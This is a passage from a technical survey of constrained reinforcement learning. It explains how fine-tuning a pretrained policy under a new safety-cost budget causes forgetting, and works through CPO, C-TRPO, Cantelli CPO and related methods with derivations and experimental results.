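In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall in one episode. The pre-trained policy had mastered the last two stages but had not been trained on the first two. During plain fine-tuning, its success rate on the final stage fell to zero within 100,000 steps, before the policy had learned to reach that stage. Overall, the policy learned no faster than a network trained from scratch.

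Wołczyk and colleagues then added *behavioural cloning*, which penalises the policy for departing from its old actions on a stored set of states from pre-training. With this penalty, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. The network had a separate output layer for each stage, so the forgetting without the penalty presumably came from changes to the earlier layers, which all stages shared.

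They also varied the task to check the explanation:

- With the familiar stages at the start of the sequence, there was no forgetting, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods.
- In a sequence where the first two stages were copies of the last two with every observation shifted by a constant, a shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting.
- Networks with two to four layers and 256 to 1,024 units per layer showed no clear link between size and forgetting.

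To measure how much of the pre-training survived, they compared learning curves. If $\text{AUC}$ is the average success over the whole of fine-tuning and $\text{AUC}^b$ is the same average for a network trained from scratch, then

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}^b}{1 - \text{AUC}^b}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect success throughout, and 0 means pre-training did not help. On the final stage, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 with one unfamiliar stage at the start and 0.00 with four. Behavioural cloning stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. The estimates for plain fine-tuning are rough (the 90% interval around 0.18 runs from −0.19 to 0.43) but far below those for cloning.

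#### NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game. The pre-trained policy had learned by imitating a rule-based program over 115 billion recorded steps, but unlike the program, it rarely left the first level. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it with a version of PPO and played 1,000 games with the final policy from each training run.

| Policy | Mean NetHack score |
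|---|---|
| Pre-trained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning lost almost nine-tenths of the original score and finished below a network with no pre-training. *Kickstarting*, which penalises departures from the old policy on the states the new policy visits, doubled the original score. However, every run with a retention method also omitted the usual bonus for random actions, which may explain part of the difference.

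They also tested single levels by loading saved games at the point where the expert program had first entered them. One level was a box-pushing puzzle that earns no immediate points but unlocks useful equipment. With plain fine-tuning, the policy lost the ability to solve it. Kickstarting also had difficulty preserving this ability because its early games never reached the puzzle, while behavioural cloning kept training on the puzzle throughout.

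In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with many rooms and few rewards, pre-training covered only Room 7 onwards and fine-tuning started from Room 1. Success in Room 7 dropped while the agent learned the earlier rooms. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, success in Room 7 stayed stable. Cloning also gave a higher final return than plain fine-tuning, but EWC gave a lower one. Kickstarting failed in this game and on the robot arm because it made the policy copy the pre-trained network in rooms and stages that it had never learned.

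#### What carries over to safety constraints

None of these experiments included a safety constraint. The interference should still carry over, because an update based on some states changes behaviour in others regardless of which signal produced it. Fine-tuning for safety may also create a gap between CLOSE and FAR states, but this is an inference and depends on the case.

A reference policy can usually do the whole task already, so its first batches of data cover all of it. This resembles the robot sequence with the familiar stages first, where nothing was forgotten. Later batches can miss part of the task if the penalty teaches a robot to stop in front of a hazard, because the robot then no longer practises whatever comes after. If engineers collect data only where the new limit applies, as they did in room A, the data misses part of the task from the start.

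The benefits of retention are less certain to carry over to constrained fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention can prevent improvement when the pre-trained policy is suboptimal. If that policy exceeds the new budget, its behavior has to change in some states, and retaining that behavior would work against the constraint.

### Evidence from larger models

The largest network in those experiments had 33 million weights, and the researchers left models with over a billion weights, and methods that train only some of the weights, for future work. Hu, Shim and colleagues tested both by fine-tuning VLA models, mainly one with 7 billion weights, on a sequence of simulated tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and an *on-policy* method, which learns only from actions the current policy has just taken. Forgetting stayed below 2% on all three main sets of tasks, without any retention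 method. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar resistance.

To find the reason, Hu, Shim and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time. In the table, "forgetting" is how far success on each task fell after the model learned it, and "unseen tasks" are tasks not used in fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

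| Training | Final success | Forgetting | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, LoRA, on-policy learning | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Imitation instead of on-policy learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network (12 million weights) | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The forgetting column understates the damage to the small network, which succeeded on 56% of the unseen tasks before fine-tuning and on none afterwards. The usual measure misses this loss because it counts only tasks learned during the sequence. The last column is more relevant to a constraint imposed on a finished policy, because the abilities at risk are those the policy already had.

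Hu, Shim and colleagues explain the effect of model size using the same geometry as the two-room calculation. In a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an update for one task barely affects another. They estimated how sensitive the old tasks were to updates for the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The large model averaged 0.02 and the small network 0.16.

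This seems to conflict with Wołczyk and colleagues' finding that size made no clear difference, but their networks were all far smaller. Size alone was not enough, since the large model forgot badly without either of the other two ingredients. LoRA alone is not enough either. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* warns that it does not reliably prevent forgetting, and the imitation run in the table is consistent with that.

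Research on language models supports the view that on-policy learning reduces forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on three language tasks and one robot task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, and the KL divergence from the original model predicted how much a model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) identifies on-policy data as a main cause of the difference. An on-policy update changes the probability of actions the policy already takes, so it cannot suddenly favour an action the policy almost never chose, whereas imitation can if the demonstrations contain that action.

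However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a language model with 3 billion parameters and concluded that KL divergence in its outputs does not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but adapted to the new task more slowly.

On-policy data also do not protect situations that fine-tuning leaves out. The robot's updates in room A could be entirely on-policy, and room B would still fall to 0.63 because of the shared weight. If the geometric explanation is right, the large models are protected because their tasks share fewer of the directions that matter.

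These studies fine-tuned models for new tasks without a separate safety cost. Coursey and colleagues did use safety costs and report high forgetting in current safe reinforcement-learning methods, though their networks were much smaller. Researchers also haven't settled how forgetting depends on the similarity between old and new tasks, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has quantified the relationship for reinforcement learning.

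### A critic that starts out wrong

Early updates can also damage a policy because they use inaccurate advantage estimates. Most methods estimate advantages with a second network, the *critic*, which predicts future return. In room A, the true advantages for reward are +0.03 for the fast route and −0.27 for the slow one. An untrained critic may rank the slow route higher, and a method that trains the policy to choose the action its critic rates highest will then make a good policy worse. PPO uses its critic less directly, but a poor critic still adds noise and bias to the updates.

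A new constraint makes this problem more likely. Constrained methods commonly use a separate critic for safety cost. If nobody recorded that cost during the original training, the cost critic has to start from scratch, even when a good reward critic exists.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, found that performance collapsed when they paired good pre-trained policies with random critics. To prevent this, they froze the policy, collected some data with it and trained only the critic on those data before fine-tuning. Without this warm-up, the method failed completely on the harder tasks. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move using human motion data, also trains the critic first, for 5,000 iterations, while the policy stays fixed.

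*EVPO* (2026) tests the cause more directly, on language models that solve small grid puzzles. In one experiment, the critic trained alone for 200 steps before the policy changed. In another, a batch average replaced the critic's predictions for the first 25 or 50 steps. Both changes improved on ordinary PPO with the same seed, so the critic's early errors were limiting the policy's performance.

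Starting the critic from another trained network does not necessarily help. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), a badly initialised critic inflated the advantages of early words in a response, and the language model stopped producing long chains of reasoning. *Cal-QL* (2023) found that critics trained cautiously on recorded data estimated values far below the true ones. When fine-tuning began, these estimates jumped and some policies lost ability.

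An untrained critic is not always harmful. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, cite recent results in which fine-tuning worked reliably with a random critic. They argue that a pre-trained critic fits the old policy rather than the one fine-tuning will produce. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), a new critic became useful after a warm-up of only 0.5% of training.

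So the danger from the critic comes mostly at the start of fine-tuning, and a warm-up reduces it with little compute but does not remove the other causes of forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen before fine-tuning on NetHack, and plain fine-tuning still collapsed.

### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test for forgetting is to run the reference policy and the fine-tuned policy from the same starting positions in situations the constraint does not affect. It helps to start both policies inside those situations, as with the saved NetHack games, because a policy that fails on the way there will appear to have lost a skill it never got to use. With 100 trips per policy across room B, the fall from 0.90 to 0.63 is nearly five standard errors, but a fall of 0.05 would be only about one, so detecting small losses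 requires many more trips.

A loss in room B cannot be an unavoidable drop, but it could still come from over-conservatism, because a robot that has learned to be cautious near a hazard may also be cautious where there is none. Recordings of the failed trips help distinguish this from forgetting, since a robot that steers well but runs out of time has probably kept the skill.

Engineers can then restore the old budget, continue training and time the recovery. The network kept most of the ability if success returns in a small fraction of the original training time, and effectively lost it if recovery takes as long as learning from scratch. The forward-transfer formula quantifies this comparison.

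Recovery can be misleading in the two-room example. Training in room A under the old budget raises $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ together to their original values, which restores the policy's behavior in room B even though it never enters that room during training. Deep networks do not return to their earlier parameters so exactly. When Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm relearned the stages it had lost, it found a different solution, and the later layers of the network never returned to their earlier state.

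Slow recovery may also mean that the network has lost plasticity. To check, engineers can train the fine-tuned network and a fresh one on an unrelated task. If the fine-tuned network learns more slowly, the problem is broader than forgetting alone. Unfinished optimisation is easier to rule out, by training longer under the new budget and checking whether return keeps rising.

The last comparison is with a policy trained from scratch under the new budget. If that policy earns more reward than the fine-tuned one while staying within the budget, at least the difference between their rewards was an avoidable loss. If it earns less, we learn little, because training from scratch may have gone badly.

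One of Chen and colleagues' experiments illustrates how these comparisons work together. Their reference policy steered a simulated ball around a circle, with a return of 166.0 and a cost of 11.0 against a limit of 20. After 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, return fell to 54.7 and cost to zero. The reference policy already met the limit, so the whole drop was avoidable, and the unused budget suggests that the fine-tuned policy was too conservative. By step 500, return recovered to 176.6, but a policy trained from scratch reached 241.7 in the same number of steps, also within the limit.

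The critics were largely responsible. On familiar states, the reward critic's ranking of actions had a correlation of −0.39 with their actual returns. Chen and colleagues retrained both critics on the original data while leaving the policy unchanged, which raised the correlation to 0.83. When they then fine-tuned with the same rule for adjusting the multiplier, return reached 580.3 after 100 steps and 603.9 after 500, with costs just under 20. Retraining only the cost critic gave a return of 64.1, and retraining only the reward critic gave 364.7, so errors in both critics had harmed fine-tuning.

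## Constrained policy optimisation and limits on each update

An update can be unsafe even when the critics are accurate. An advantage measures the effect of one action, assuming the old policy chooses every later action, and the training data cover only states that the old policy visits. The further an update moves the policy, the less useful those data are for predicting how it will behave. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore restricts each new policy to a small region around the current one and requires its predicted cost to be within the budget.

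### Why old data predict only nearby policies

Let $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later visits given less weight. The change in return from a policy $\pi$ to a new policy $\pi'$ is exactly

$$J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The average on the right is over states that the *new* policy visits, and nobody has data from those states before running it. Trust-region methods use $\rho_\pi$ instead, which they can estimate from the old policy's episodes. The substitution changes nothing in room A, because the robot makes only one choice there, but in a longer task, changing an early action leads to different states later.

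Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how different those states can be:

$$\sum_s \big|\rho_{\pi'}(s) - \rho_\pi(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probability. If the robot's probability of taking the fast route falls from 90% to 50%, the distance is 0.4.

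At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front is 198. The left-hand side can never exceed 2, so the inequality no longer rules anything out once the action probabilities differ by just over 1% on average. Differences this small can still greatly change which states a policy visits. A robot with a 1% chance of acting differently at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and a single different action may be enough to put it in another part of the building.

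To turn this into a bound on return, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The error from using the old states is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum above, so

$$J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi,\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \;-\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\big].$$

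This is the *performance-difference bound*. For cost, the same argument gives an upper bound, with a plus sign before the last term. We can then use the standard inequality $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ to replace total variation with KL divergence, which trust-region methods limit.

### The two guarantees

At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return that satisfies a limit on predicted cost and a limit on policy shift:

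$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The bar means an average over the states the current policy $\pi_k$ visits. If the update solves this problem exactly, the performance-difference bound gives two guarantees:

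$$J_R(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J_R(\pi_k) - \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof of the first bound relies on CPO always being able to leave the policy unchanged, which would give a predicted gain of zero. The policy it chooses must therefore have a predicted gain of at least zero, so only the error term can make the true change negative.

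That argument assumes that the current policy already meets the budget, so leaving it unchanged is allowed. A reference policy usually doesn't meet a new, tighter budget. In that case, the guarantee about return doesn't apply during the first phase of fine-tuning, when the policy is most likely to lose return. The guarantee about cost still holds if some policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the budget.

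The numbers are also discouraging. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one update could lower the return by

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140.$$

A policy that earns at most one unit of reward per step has a return of at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the guarantee allows a loss larger than the policy's maximum return. At the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the allowed loss is about 563 and the maximum return is 200. The theorem assumes exact advantages, so neither calculation includes errors in estimating them.

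A bound this loose gives almost no information about any particular update, but it still helps in designing the method. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest policy shift in any state, which nobody can measure from samples. This one uses the average over visited states, so it justifies limiting a quantity that training already estimates. The worst-case loss scales with the square root of $\delta$, so halving it requires a $\delta$ four times smaller, and reducing it from 140 to 1 requires a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller. The bound is more informative for short tasks. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest loss is 1.3 out of a possible return of 10.

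Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never lowers the return and never exceeds the budget, provided the initial policy meets it. This update subtracts the worst-case error from the predicted return and adds it to the predicted cost. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, these corrections are so large that the policy would barely change, so CPO drops them and keeps a fixed limit on KL divergence.

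### Computing one update

Even without the corrections, the problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network. CPO solves an approximation that is accurate for small steps. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights, $g$ the gradient of return, $b$ the gradient of cost, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the *excess cost*, which is negative when part of the budget is unused. The approximate problem is

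$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

Return and cost become linear in $x$. The KL divergence becomes quadratic, because its value and slope are zero at the current policy. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the action probabilities in the visited states.

We can solve this by putting a price on each limit: the multiplier $\lambda$ for cost, and a second price $\eta$ for policy shift. Setting the derivative of $g^\top x - \lambda(c + b^\top x) - \eta(\tfrac12 x^\top H x - \delta)$ to zero gives

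$$x = \frac{1}{\eta}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

The search over thousands of weights has become a search over two numbers, which is called solving the *dual* problem. With a single budget there is a formula. Write $q = g^\top H^{-1} g$, $r = g^\top H^{-1} b$ and $s = b^\top H^{-1} b$. When both limits bind,

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r + \eta c}{s}.$$

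If a network has two weights and $g = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.02$, the KL limit caps the step length at $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. If cost did not matter, the best step would be $(0.2, 0)$, which gains 0.2 in reward and adds 0.12 to the cost.

Now suppose the policy exceeds its budget by 0.05. The formulas give $\eta \approx 4.13$ and $\lambda \approx 0.81$, and the step is about $(0.125, -0.156)$. This step removes the excess cost exactly and gains 0.125 in reward.

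To remove the excess cost, the step must include a component of length 0.05 directly against the cost gradient, which loses 0.03 in reward. The rest of the step, of length $\sqrt{0.2^2 - 0.05^2} \approx 0.194$, can go in the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, where it gains 0.155 in reward without affecting cost.

The approximations can fail, so CPO checks the proposed step against the sampled data. If the estimated cost or KL divergence is over its limit, a *backtracking line search* shortens the step and checks again. Computing $H^{-1}$ would be impractical for a large network, so CPO instead finds the products it needs with an iterative method called conjugate gradients. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) criticises trust-region methods for the computation needed to handle this matrix, and points to evidence that simpler gradient methods perform as well or better on robot-control benchmarks.

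#### When no step is good enough

Suppose instead that the excess cost is 0.3. A step of length 0.2 can lower the cost by at most 0.2, so no allowed step meets the budget. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and lowers cost as fast as the KL limit permits:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

In the example, this step is $(-0.12, -0.16)$. It lowers cost by 0.2, which leaves an excess of 0.1, and lowers reward by 0.12. Another step would lower cost by only 0.1 but raise reward by 0.079. CPO doesn't use it because it would leave the policy further over budget.

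### Tightening a budget suddenly or in stages

These calculations suggest that how an engineer tightens a budget affects how much performance the policy loses while it adjusts. The table shows three updates of the two-weight example, assuming that the gradients stay the same. The policy starts at its old budget, and the final budget is 0.3 lower. Each cell gives the excess over the final budget, then the total change in reward since the start.

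| Schedule | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut of 0.3 | 0.10, −0.120 | 0, −0.041 | 0, +0.119 |
| Two cuts of 0.15 | 0.15, +0.016 | 0, +0.032 | 0, +0.192 |
| Three cuts of 0.1 | 0.20, +0.079 | 0.10, +0.157 | 0, +0.236 |

The sudden cut and the two-stage cut both meet the final budget after two updates, but the two-stage cut never lowers the reward. With a sudden cut, CPO uses its whole first update to reduce cost. The staged cuts avoid recovery steps, so part of every update goes towards increasing reward.

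If a policy uses exactly its old budget, one update can meet a budget cut of at most $\sqrt{2\delta s}$. CPO already computes $s$ at every update, so an engineer could use this maximum to choose the size of each stage. In the example, the maximum is 0.2, and cuts of up to 0.16 do not reduce reward.

However, staging keeps the policy over the final budget for longer. If the robot is learning in a real building and the budget limits collisions with people, a temporary loss of reward is probably better than the extra collisions. Staging is easier to justify in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody.

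It is harder to say whether staging leads to a better *final* policy. With fixed gradients, the reward lost in the first update is permanent, but a real policy may regain it in later updates and reach the same point on the frontier. The loss is more likely to last if a long run of recovery steps, in which reward has no influence, makes the policy forget a skill.

Tightening the budget in stages sometimes has no benefit. The robot in room A can lower its cost only by taking the fast route less often, which always lowers its success. With $\delta = 0.01$, each update can at first lower the expected cost by about 0.017, and that cost starts 0.26 above the new budget. A sudden cut to the budget would therefore begin with several recovery steps, but a staged cut would pass through the same policies.

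None of the trust-region papers here compares sudden and staged cuts on a policy that is already trained, so the case for staging rests mainly on the arithmetic. Belouadah and colleagues make the related argument that aiming for the budget in a single update is too aggressive when the gradients are noisy. They derive the shortest step that brings cost back to the budget, whose length is the excess divided by the length of the cost gradient, but aim to remove only a fraction of the excess. With a fraction of one half, the first target in our example would be a reduction of 0.15, as in the two-stage schedule.

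CSPO adds this correction to a Lagrangian objective, so reward still influences updates while the policy is over budget. In the reported comparisons with other methods, CSPO returns to safety faster and preserves reward well. But those methods differ from CSPO in other ways too, so the comparisons do not show how much the gradual target contributes.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. One was the circle task on which they also tried fixed penalties. In the other, the robot earned 10 points for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained a point mass and a four-legged robot on both tasks, and a simple humanoid only on the circle task. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

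The main comparison was with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region but adjusted its multiplier gradually, whereas CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit on every task, generally without reducing return. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. On the circle task with the four-legged robot, its cost was close to the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting with a very high multiplier kept the point mass safe but could substantially reduce its return.

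Some of CPO's success came from a safety margin. On every task except the one where a point mass collects apples, the researchers increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. They applied the budget to this larger cost and reported it in the main results. When they measured the true cost, CPO without the margin came close to satisfying the constraint, and the margin removed almost all of the remaining violation. On the more complex robots, they also had to change how they estimated cost advantages, because the standard setting exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps.

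These experiments showed that a neural-network policy could learn under a budget while staying near it for most of training. But they all trained new policies, so they do not show what CPO does to a skilled policy that is suddenly over budget. Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO, even on new policies. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes CPO as oscillating around the budget with large overshoots. It attributes this to noisy cost estimates and to the budget having no effect on an update until the policy is close to it.

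### A trust region that excludes unsafe policies

Their own method, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), addresses the second cause by changing the shape of the trust region. CPO defines its trust region without regard to cost, and the budget then cuts off part of it. C-TRPO instead measures policy shift so that moves towards the budget count as longer.

Let $m = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ be the unused part of the budget and $a$ the predicted increase in cost. C-TRPO adds a *barrier* term to the KL divergence:

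$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) + \beta\big[\phi(m - a) - \phi(m) + \phi'(m)\,a\big] \le \delta, \qquad \phi(x) = x \ln x.$$

The added term is zero if predicted cost does not change, and Milosevic and colleagues define it as infinite if predicted cost exceeds the budget. The parameter $\beta$ sets its strength. For small steps, the term adds $(\beta/m)\,b b^\top$ to $H$, so the region shrinks in the direction that changes cost as the remaining budget decreases.

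In the earlier example, with 0.05 of the budget unused and $\beta = 1$, CPO's step gains 0.185 in reward and uses the entire 0.05, while C-TRPO's step gains 0.162 and uses only 0.007. C-TRPO's policy gains slightly less reward but keeps most of its margin, so an error in the cost estimate is less likely to put it over budget.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the C-TRPO update approaches the CPO update. An idealised version of C-TRPO with exact costs never leaves the safe set if it starts inside. The real algorithm estimates the costs, so it can leave the set. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates on one task, violations during training increased.

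C-TRPO was compared with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with speed limits and four with navigation around hazards. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. C-TRPO's return was competitive with the best methods, and its average cost at the end of training was within the budget, while CPO's was not. C-TRPO's budget violations, summed over the whole of training, were also notably lower than those of the other methods with high returns. P3O, a penalty method, had an even lower total, but its cost stayed far below the budget and it earned less reward, which fits the definition of over-conservatism.

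If the reference policy is over the new budget when fine-tuning starts, C-TRPO uses the same kind of recovery step as CPO, so its reshaped region does not protect reward during recovery. In the experiments, ordinary updates resumed only once cost had fallen to 80% of the budget. In room A, the expected cost would have to fall to 0.08 before updates took success into account again.

Tests of this rule are also the closest thing to evidence on budget schedules. The rule sets a temporary target tighter than the real budget and relaxes it later, the reverse of tightening in stages. When Milosevic and colleagues tested it separately, it reduced violations for both CPO and C-TRPO but slightly lowered C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without the rule still had fewer violations than CPO with it, so most of C-TRPO's advantage seems to come from the reshaped region. These results suggest that changing the budget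 during training affects both safety and return, but none of the runs started from a trained policy.

### Limiting more than the average cost

CPO and C-TRPO limit only the average cost. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, point out that two policies can have the same average cost and very different risks. Suppose both average 20, with standard deviations of 2 and 10, and the robot breaks at a cost of 30 or more. If costs follow a bell curve, the first policy almost never breaks the robot, while the second breaks it on about 16% of trips.

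Kim and Oh extended the trust-region approach to limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. They report achieving 1.93 times the performance of their baselines while meeting the constraint on every task. To make the calculation practical, they assumed that total cost follows a bell curve.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid that assumption. They limit the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds $d$ to some small value $\alpha$. If $\mu$ is the mean of $C$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with $\mu < d$,

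$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d - \mu)^2}.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\alpha$ gives the constraint that the method enforces:

$$d - \mu \ge \sigma\sqrt{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.02$ the square root is exactly 7, so the average cost has to be seven standard deviations below the limit. About two would be enough under a bell curve, but the rule has to work for every distribution. It is exact for the worst distributions, including the one in room A, where the cost of a trip is either 0 or 1 and the inequality with $d = 1$ gives the true probability of a clip.

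Using this in a trust-region update requires predicting how $\sigma$ will change, which requires the average of $C^2$. Including the cost so far, $y_t$, in the policy's state lets $C^2$ be written as a sum of per-step costs. Without discounting, each step contributes $c_t^2 + 2y_t c_t$. For costs of 1 and then 2, the contributions are 1 and $4 + 4 = 8$, which add up to $3^2 = 9$.

Recovery has two levels. If no allowed update can bring the average cost below $d$, the method minimises the average cost alone. If an update can do this but none can satisfy the full constraint, the method minimises the violation of the full constraint while keeping the predicted average cost within the limit. Neither level uses the reward, so a strict $\alpha$ may prolong the phase in which fine-tuning does not optimise for the task.

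Tangri and Calliess compared the method with others on three tasks, using 30 random seeds and tolerating a 2% probability that an episode exceeds the limit. In the first task, a four-legged robot has to run without using too much battery. In the second, a robot moves to a target while avoiding hazards. The third is a small grid with icy tiles. The version of CPO they tested limits the probability directly by counting each episode as 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. CVaR-CPO limits the average of the worst episodes. All figures are averages over the second half of training.

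| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Cantelli CPO | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Hazards | Cantelli CPO | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Icy grid | Cantelli CPO | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

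Cantelli CPO met the limit most reliably, tying with CVaR-CPO on the hazard task, but earned the least reward of the three methods on every task. CPO earned more but broke the limit in nearly every run, so its rewards don't show what was possible within the limit. Some of Cantelli CPO's lost reward was probably avoidable, because its battery robot exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of episodes when 2% was allowed. CVaR-CPO had a higher average reward than Cantelli CPO on the hazard task, though with 30 seeds the difference was within the margin of error.

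The constraint worked partly because it was stricter than necessary. Every run on the battery and hazard tasks ended up violating the Cantelli constraint. The median battery run was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit instead of the required seven, but the inequality's extra margin kept the true probability of exceeding the limit low. The experiments also used undiscounted costs, for which the method's worst-case bound on a single update is infinite, so the theory gives no guarantees for these runs.

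They do give a strong reason not to assume a bell curve. At 6.1 standard deviations, a bell curve predicts about one violation in a billion episodes, but the real rate was roughly two million times higher. Kim and Oh's formula could therefore badly underestimate the risk on tasks like these.

Using averages and standard deviations also reduces noise. When violations are rare, a method that only counts them learns from very few episodes, whereas every episode with any cost helps to estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This advantage is large for the battery robot, which incurs some cost at every step. It disappears when most episodes have no cost, as in room A and in many tasks where only collisions incur a cost.

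### Many small steps

CPO, C-TRPO and Cantelli CPO all centre each trust region on the previous policy, so none of them limits the total distance from the reference policy. This matters more in fine-tuning than in training from scratch.

In room A, reducing use of the fast route from 90% of trips to 25% takes about 11 updates at $\delta = 0.01$. The KL divergence of the last policy from the reference policy is 1.19, more than 100 times the limit on one update. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so 11 equal steps in the same direction produce about $11^2$ times the divergence of one.

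The KL limit does not protect room B either, because the robot never goes there during fine-tuning. CPO's steps change the two weights of our small network equally, just as plain gradient descent did, so success in room B ends at the same 0.63. Each update lowers success there by only two or three percentage points, which is hard to detect.

A smaller $\delta$ does not limit the total distance the policy moves. Dividing $\delta$ by four halves the length of each step, so the robot reaches the same policy in about 21 updates instead of 11. Limiting the total distance requires a training term or rule that refers to the reference policy.

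## Lagrangian methods and unstable safety penalties

CPO calculates a new penalty weight for safety cost at every update, while Lagrangian methods keep a running weight, the multiplier $\lambda$, and adjust it slightly after each batch of episodes. They need no large matrix computations and fit easily into PPO, which makes them practical for large policies such as VLA models. But $\lambda$ rises late after a violation and falls late once the policy is safe again, so a policy that was good at its task can lose much of that ability before $\lambda$ comes down.

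### Two alternating updates

The budget enters the objective through a second optimisation, over $\lambda$:

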